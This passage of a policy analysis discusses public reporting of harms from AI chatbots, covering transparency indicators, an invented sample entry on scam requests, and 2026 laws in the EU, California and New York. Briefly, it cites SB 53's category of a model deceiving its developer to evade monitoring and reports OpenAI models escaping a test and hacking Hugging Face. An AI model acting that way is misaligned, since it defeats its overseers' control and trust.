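Bommasani and colleagues propose that reports cover the 100 indicators of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which most of the researchers helped to create. Of these indicators, 32 concern the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 33 concern the model itself, and 35 concern its release and use. The last group includes how often users break the rules, how accurately the developer detects violations, and whether users can appeal. The researchers warn that a count of detected violations is not enough, and suggest that developers estimate the total from random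 samples, as social media companies do. A developer that withholds an item would keep its heading in the report so that readers can see the omission and, where possible, would explain why.

To show what such a report might contain, the researchers compiled an example from the best disclosures of nine developers. They could fill in 82 of the 100 items. Several of the 18 missing items covered usage statistics and impact, which a reader interested in harm would want most.

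They also checked how many of the indicators appeared in six government policies, as these stood in February 2024.

| Policy | Resources | Model | Release and use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 9 | 13 | 8 | 30 |
| US AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (a bill) | 10 | 7 | 3 | 20 |
| G7 code of conduct | 0 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Canada's voluntary code | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| White House voluntary commitments | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
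| US executive order on AI | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Together, the six policies covered 43 of the 100 indicators. For those 43, governments mostly wanted descriptions of a model's capabilities, limitations and risks, and did not specify how precise any number had to be. A developer could have complied with several of these policies without counting anything its users did.

A large gap in the proposal is verification. Bernard (2024), in *Constructing Transparency Reporting for AI Foundation Models*, points out that outsiders could seldom check such reports unless the law also gave them access or required audits. A standard form makes companies' figures easier to compare, but those figures can still be bad estimates.

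### What one entry could look like

The table below applies the principles to a single harm. The developer and all its figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Category | Requests for help with a scam |
| Definition | The user asks for a message, script or plan for tricking a real person out of money or account details. Fiction and staff training do not count. Misleading sales emails have their own entry. |
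| Unit and period | Accounts that made at least one such request in June |
| Denominator | 100 million consumer accounts active in June, including any the developer has since banned. The total excludes business and API customers. |
| Sampling | A classifier flagged 190,000 accounts and rated 2 million more as borderline. Reviewers checked random samples of 2,000 flagged, 10,000 borderline and 20,000 other accounts, and confirmed 948, 40 and 0 cases. |
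| Estimate | 0.10% of accounts, or about 98,000 |
| Range | 0.09–0.12%. This covers sampling error but not mistakes by reviewers. |
| Classifier's error rates | Precision 47% (45–50%), recall about 92% but possibly as low as 80%, false positive rate about 0.10% |
| Agreement between reviewers | 80% of the accounts that at least one of two reviewers judged to be a case |
| Action taken | The developer banned 45,000 accounts for this reason |
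| Changes since the last report | The definition now includes fake job offers. Under the old definition the rate is 0.08% (0.07–0.10%), compared with 0.09% (0.08–0.11%) six months ago. The classifier is the same. |

The estimate of about 98,000 cases combines about 90,000 flagged accounts (47.4% of that group) with about 8,000 borderline ones (0.4%). Reviewers found no cases in a sample of 20,000 other accounts, but with a sample of that size, there could still be up to about 15,000 cases among all the other accounts. Those possible cases make up most of the gap between the estimate and the top of the range.

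The last row shows that scam requests rose from 0.09% to 0.10% of accounts because the definition changed. Under the old definition the rate fell slightly, and the two ranges overlap so much that the fall may be due to chance. A newspaper that saw only the headline figures would report a rise. The entry also lets readers compare the number of bans with the number of accounts that asked for help with a scam. If all the bans were correct, the developer banned a little under half of those accounts.

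Producing an entry like this one would intrude on users' privacy. Reviewers would look through conversations from 32,000 accounts, or about one in 3,000, and roughly 31,000 of those users would have done nothing wrong. The developer could strip out names first, or have a language model label most of the sample and people check a part of it. Reviewers would still intrude by reading conversations, but publishing the total of 98,000 would add almost nothing to the intrusion, because nobody could identify a person from that number. A breakdown by town or employer might make some people identifiable.

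Reviewing 32,000 accounts for the entry would also take about 5,300 hours at ten minutes an account, or three people working full time for a year. Twenty such entries twice a year would occupy about 120 people, or fewer if the 20,000 accounts from the lowest-risk group were used for many categories at once. OpenAI or Google could easily afford that. A developer with a million users would need nearly as large a sample for an equally narrow range and could not afford to review it, which is a good reason to exempt small companies. Bommasani and colleagues did not estimate the cost of their reports, but they expected one standard format to save money for developers that now answer to several governments.

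Developers have a weak case for withholding most rows of the entry as trade secrets, since OpenAI already publishes its number of weekly users and a percentage of scam requests would not help a competitor build a better model. They have a stronger case for withholding the classifier's instructions and examples of requests it missed, which would help scammers too. Developers could give these to an auditor or a regulator instead.

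### What the law required in December 2026

No law examined here requires developers to publish anything close to this entry. Several do require some reporting, and the table below lists the requirements most relevant to harm in use.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What developers report | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, serious-incident duty | In force | Single incidents | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
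| EU Digital Services Act, for ChatGPT | Basic duties in force, further ones due by January 2027 | Totals of notices and moderation decisions, then also risk assessments and audits | The public, with confidential parts removed |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Single incidents | A state office |
| California's SB 243 | In force, with the first annual reports due from July 2027 | A total of referrals to crisis services | The public, through a state website |
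| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Single incidents | A state office |

#### The European Union

Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine these developers a year later.

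A voluntary Code of Practice sets out the details for companies that sign it. They have two days to make a first report on a serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm. They also agree to look for incidents outside their own records, such as in police and media reports, which is sensible because a developer's records do not show whether a user later died.

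On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT must meet further duties by January 2027, including assessing risks to minors and to users' mental well-being. Its search function had a declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold of 45 million.

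Most people use ChatGPT to chat, and many chats involve no web search. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) consider it unsettled whether ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act applies to the chat function. They see a case that it does, because the Act covers risks from a service's "related systems". If the Commission disagrees, a suicidal teenager's conversation with ChatGPT might fall outside OpenAI's risk assessment if it never triggers a search.

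The designation also lets researchers approved by a national regulator request OpenAI's data to study such risks. This could become the first way for outsiders to study ChatGPT's private data without the company's invitation. Anthropic, by contrast, chose the three teams that studied Claude. Researchers using the Act still wouldn't receive a regularly reported rate of harm, because its reporting template doesn't include one.

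#### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new model. This report has little in common with the reports discussed so far, since it comes out before the public has used the model and lists such things as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may remove trade secrets, but must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

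The law's other main channel is incident reporting. A developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without authorisation, and a person is killed or injured as a result;
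- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. It must also come about in one of a few ways, such as expert help with a biological weapon. If a chatbot contributed to a hundred separate suicides, none of them would meet this definition.

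Shortly before passing SB 53, legislators limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The consequences became clear within a year, when OpenAI's own models escaped from a test and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and SB 53 did not cover the incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

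The public cannot use California's open-records law to obtain the incident reports. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary with anonymised totals, but the first summary may contain little because the definition of an incident is so narrow.

SB 243 comes closest to requiring companies to report a figure on harm that occurs when people use their systems. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Each year, operators must report how many times they referred users to a crisis service and describe their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. A state office will publish the data.

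This total, like a count of bans, can double without any change in users' behaviour, for instance if the company starts showing the helpline number at the first mention of sadness. The law requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but it does not require them to publish a rate, a number of users or the classifier's error rates.

#### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, while California allows 15 days. Illinois has passed a similar law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as common to all three states' laws. If other states copy these laws, the United States will have many channels for reporting disasters but will still lack one for reporting how often chatbots give children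 dangerous advice.

### Should incident reports come first?

Legislators have good reasons to start with incident reports. Random samples usually miss very rare events, but a single report of one may be enough to act on. Australia's government did not hear about the breach of its Medicare portal for about three months, and it would not have learned of it sooner from a percentage published every six months. Incident reports also save reviewers from having to read thousands of innocent conversations.

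What developers must report depends on what counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. Under that definition, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face hack even if nobody had lost anything. A broad definition brings in more reports, so somebody has to identify the urgent ones. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, treats how to do this as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

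Drug regulation again offers a model. The United States has a scheme for reporting side effects much like Britain's Yellow Card, and manufacturers must pass on any reports they receive. The Food and Drug Administration had collected more than 27 million reports by September 2023 and makes the data public. Bommasani and colleagues think a similar system for AI would complement regular reports.

Incident reports work best for events with a date and a victim, such as an AI agent breaking into a computer system. They work poorly for gradual harms, such as that to a man who stops seeing his friends because he prefers his chatbot. As with reports of drug side effects, the number of incident reports cannot show how common a problem is. Prioritizing incident reports for harms like distress and bad medical advice would mean waiting for the worst cases and still not knowing how many there were.

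### Should only governments see the figures?

A developer can tell a regulator things it could not safely publish. If 60 people asked how to hide a tracker in a former partner's car, a confidential report could describe the requests and how the model answered, even though the group is too small to include in a public report. A developer may also be more candid about a failing safeguard if scammers and journalists will not see the report.

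Governments can also connect developers' figures with other records. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop proposed in 2024 that governments combine information on which products contain a model, how people use those products, and what incidents and effects follow. A health ministry might compare a chatbot's crisis conversations with hospital admissions in the same region and month. A developer could not make this comparison because it sees only the conversations. The comparison would not prove that the chatbot caused any of the admissions.

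These advantages depend on governments having enough staff to check the data and continuing to want it. Of the six policies, only the US executive order had developers report solely to the government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. If developers publish regular reports, a new administration can't withdraw the ones already public.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the US Food and Drug Administration tested random products in 1994, 48% had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. The two agencies responsible for food labels later stopped doing random checks. Those agencies employ many scientists, while few regulators employ people who could evaluate a classifier. Competitors have a commercial reason to challenge a false label, but they can't challenge a figure reported only to the government.

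A developer could publish some information and give further details only to a regulator. For example, it could publish the entry on scam requests and give the regulator the classifier's instructions, a sample of the labelled conversations and the groups too small to publish. The regulator could then check the published number, which journalists cannot do.

### Should publication stay voluntary?

The best argument for voluntary reporting is that nobody yet knows which figures are worth requiring. If a government in 2020 had required social media companies to report a single number on hate speech, it might well have chosen the proactive rate, which was rising impressively but did not show how much hate speech the companies had missed. Companies would then have spent years improving that number. A law written in 2024 would probably not have mentioned emotional attachment to a chatbot. OpenAI's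 figures on distress and Anthropic's on disempowerment came from the companies trying out new measurements that no regulator had required.

Singer and colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in policies that don't work, but waiting leaves people exposed to harm. SB 53 partly addresses this by having developers design their own safety practices and the government check their claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* called this approach "trust but verify".

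In the United States, a mandate also has to comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. Bommasani and colleagues note that courts apply different tests to different kinds of disclosure, but the government must always show that a requirement is properly tailored to an important enough goal. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The judges thought this forced companies to give opinions on controversial subjects. Requiring reports on a category like "political misinformation" would invite the same challenge, but a law that defined scams and required companies only to report a count would probably be easier to defend.

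Voluntary reporting is unreliable because companies stop doing it. New voluntary reports from the major platforms declined steeply after 2021, according to Bommasani and colleagues, and OpenAI appears not to have repeated the shares it published in October 2025. Coverage also varies between companies. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) recorded that OpenAI had formal plans for responding to AI safety incidents, but found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), a study for a state legislative commission, concluded that companies had not shown enough commitment to confirming safety voluntarily and that legislators should act, although the science was still developing.

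### The case for compulsory public figures

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety lead, made this case the day after the company published its figures on distress. In a New York Times essay, reprinted as DT Next's *Moral hazard*, he called for regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps quarterly. He thought the reports of YouTube, Meta and Reddit, though imperfect, let the public follow progress and put pressure on the companies. OpenAI had just announced that it had mitigated the problem and would allow erotic content for adults. Adler objected that without earlier figures, nobody could tell whether things had improved. He hoped companies would publish such reports voluntarily, but expected that laws might be necessary because companies are tempted to cut corners when they compete.

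If OpenAI had followed his advice, readers would have had four more sets of figures by the end of October 2026. They could have seen whether the share of users with signs of suicidal planning rose or fell when the company changed its model.

Three former US officials, two from the Federal Trade Commission and one from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, took a similar view in a commentary for Georgetown Law (2025). They asked why OpenAI had counted psychosis and self-harm but not addiction to drugs or alcohol. They wanted consistent criteria and figures over time, and a public log of incidents and the company's response to each. The choice of categories matters as much as the schedule, because a company that picks its own subjects can report every quarter and still leave out the most serious harm.

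A regulator could require only a few figures at first, which would address the objection that no one yet knows which figures are the right ones. It might define five categories, including scams, suicidal planning and sexual images of real people, and review them every two years. When it changed a definition, developers would report once under both the old and new versions, as in the sample entry. They could still publish anything else they liked.

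#### Companies that look harder

Any reporting requirement can put honest companies at a disadvantage. Suppose two developers receive the same number of scam requests, but the first detects 90% of them and the second detects 30%. If the law requires only a count of detected cases, the first developer will appear to have three times as many scam requests. Requiring developers to have people label a random sample of requests removes most of this disadvantage, because developers can use the sample to estimate how many cases their classifiers missed. Both developers would then report about the same rate of scam requests, and the second would also have to report that its classifier's recall was 30%.

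Lawsuits are a harder problem. Shen and colleagues studied a California law on training data under which honest disclosure can give copyright owners grounds to sue. They calculate that a developer may be better off disclosing too little, since the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. Similarly, a family suing over a relative's suicide could use a developer's count of suicidal users as evidence. Legislators could raise the fine for missing or false figures until developers no longer gain by withholding them. They could also keep the figures out of court, but that would take evidence away from people with a genuine claim.

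Companies can also respond by reporting too much. When US food makers had to declare sesame, more products began to list it, because a company was less likely to be penalised for declaring sesame wrongly than for failing to declare it. The same incentive may partly explain Amazon's million reports of abuse images, nearly all of which were false. The sample entry discourages over-reporting by showing the classifier's precision beside the estimate.

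#### Disclosure that changes nothing

The most fundamental objection is that the figures might be accurate and public but still useless. Shen and colleagues call this the impact gap. For example, US home buyers receive as many as 50 disclosure forms, which overwhelm them and do not stop predatory lending. Even a reader who understands a disclosure needs a better alternative to switch to, and every popular chatbot may have the same fault.

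A parent who reads that 0.10% of accounts asked for help with a scam can do little with that figure. Shen and colleagues therefore suggest designing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can explain them to everyone else. A reporter who has the same figure from five developers can ask the one with the highest rate to explain it, and a regulator can use the figures to decide whose records to inspect first.

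The law can also require a developer to respond when its reported rate rises by more than the uncertainty range could explain. The developer might have to give the regulator an explanation and a plan within 60 days, and let an auditor relabel part of its sample. A fine for a high rate would be simpler, but it would give the developer a reason to find fewer cases.
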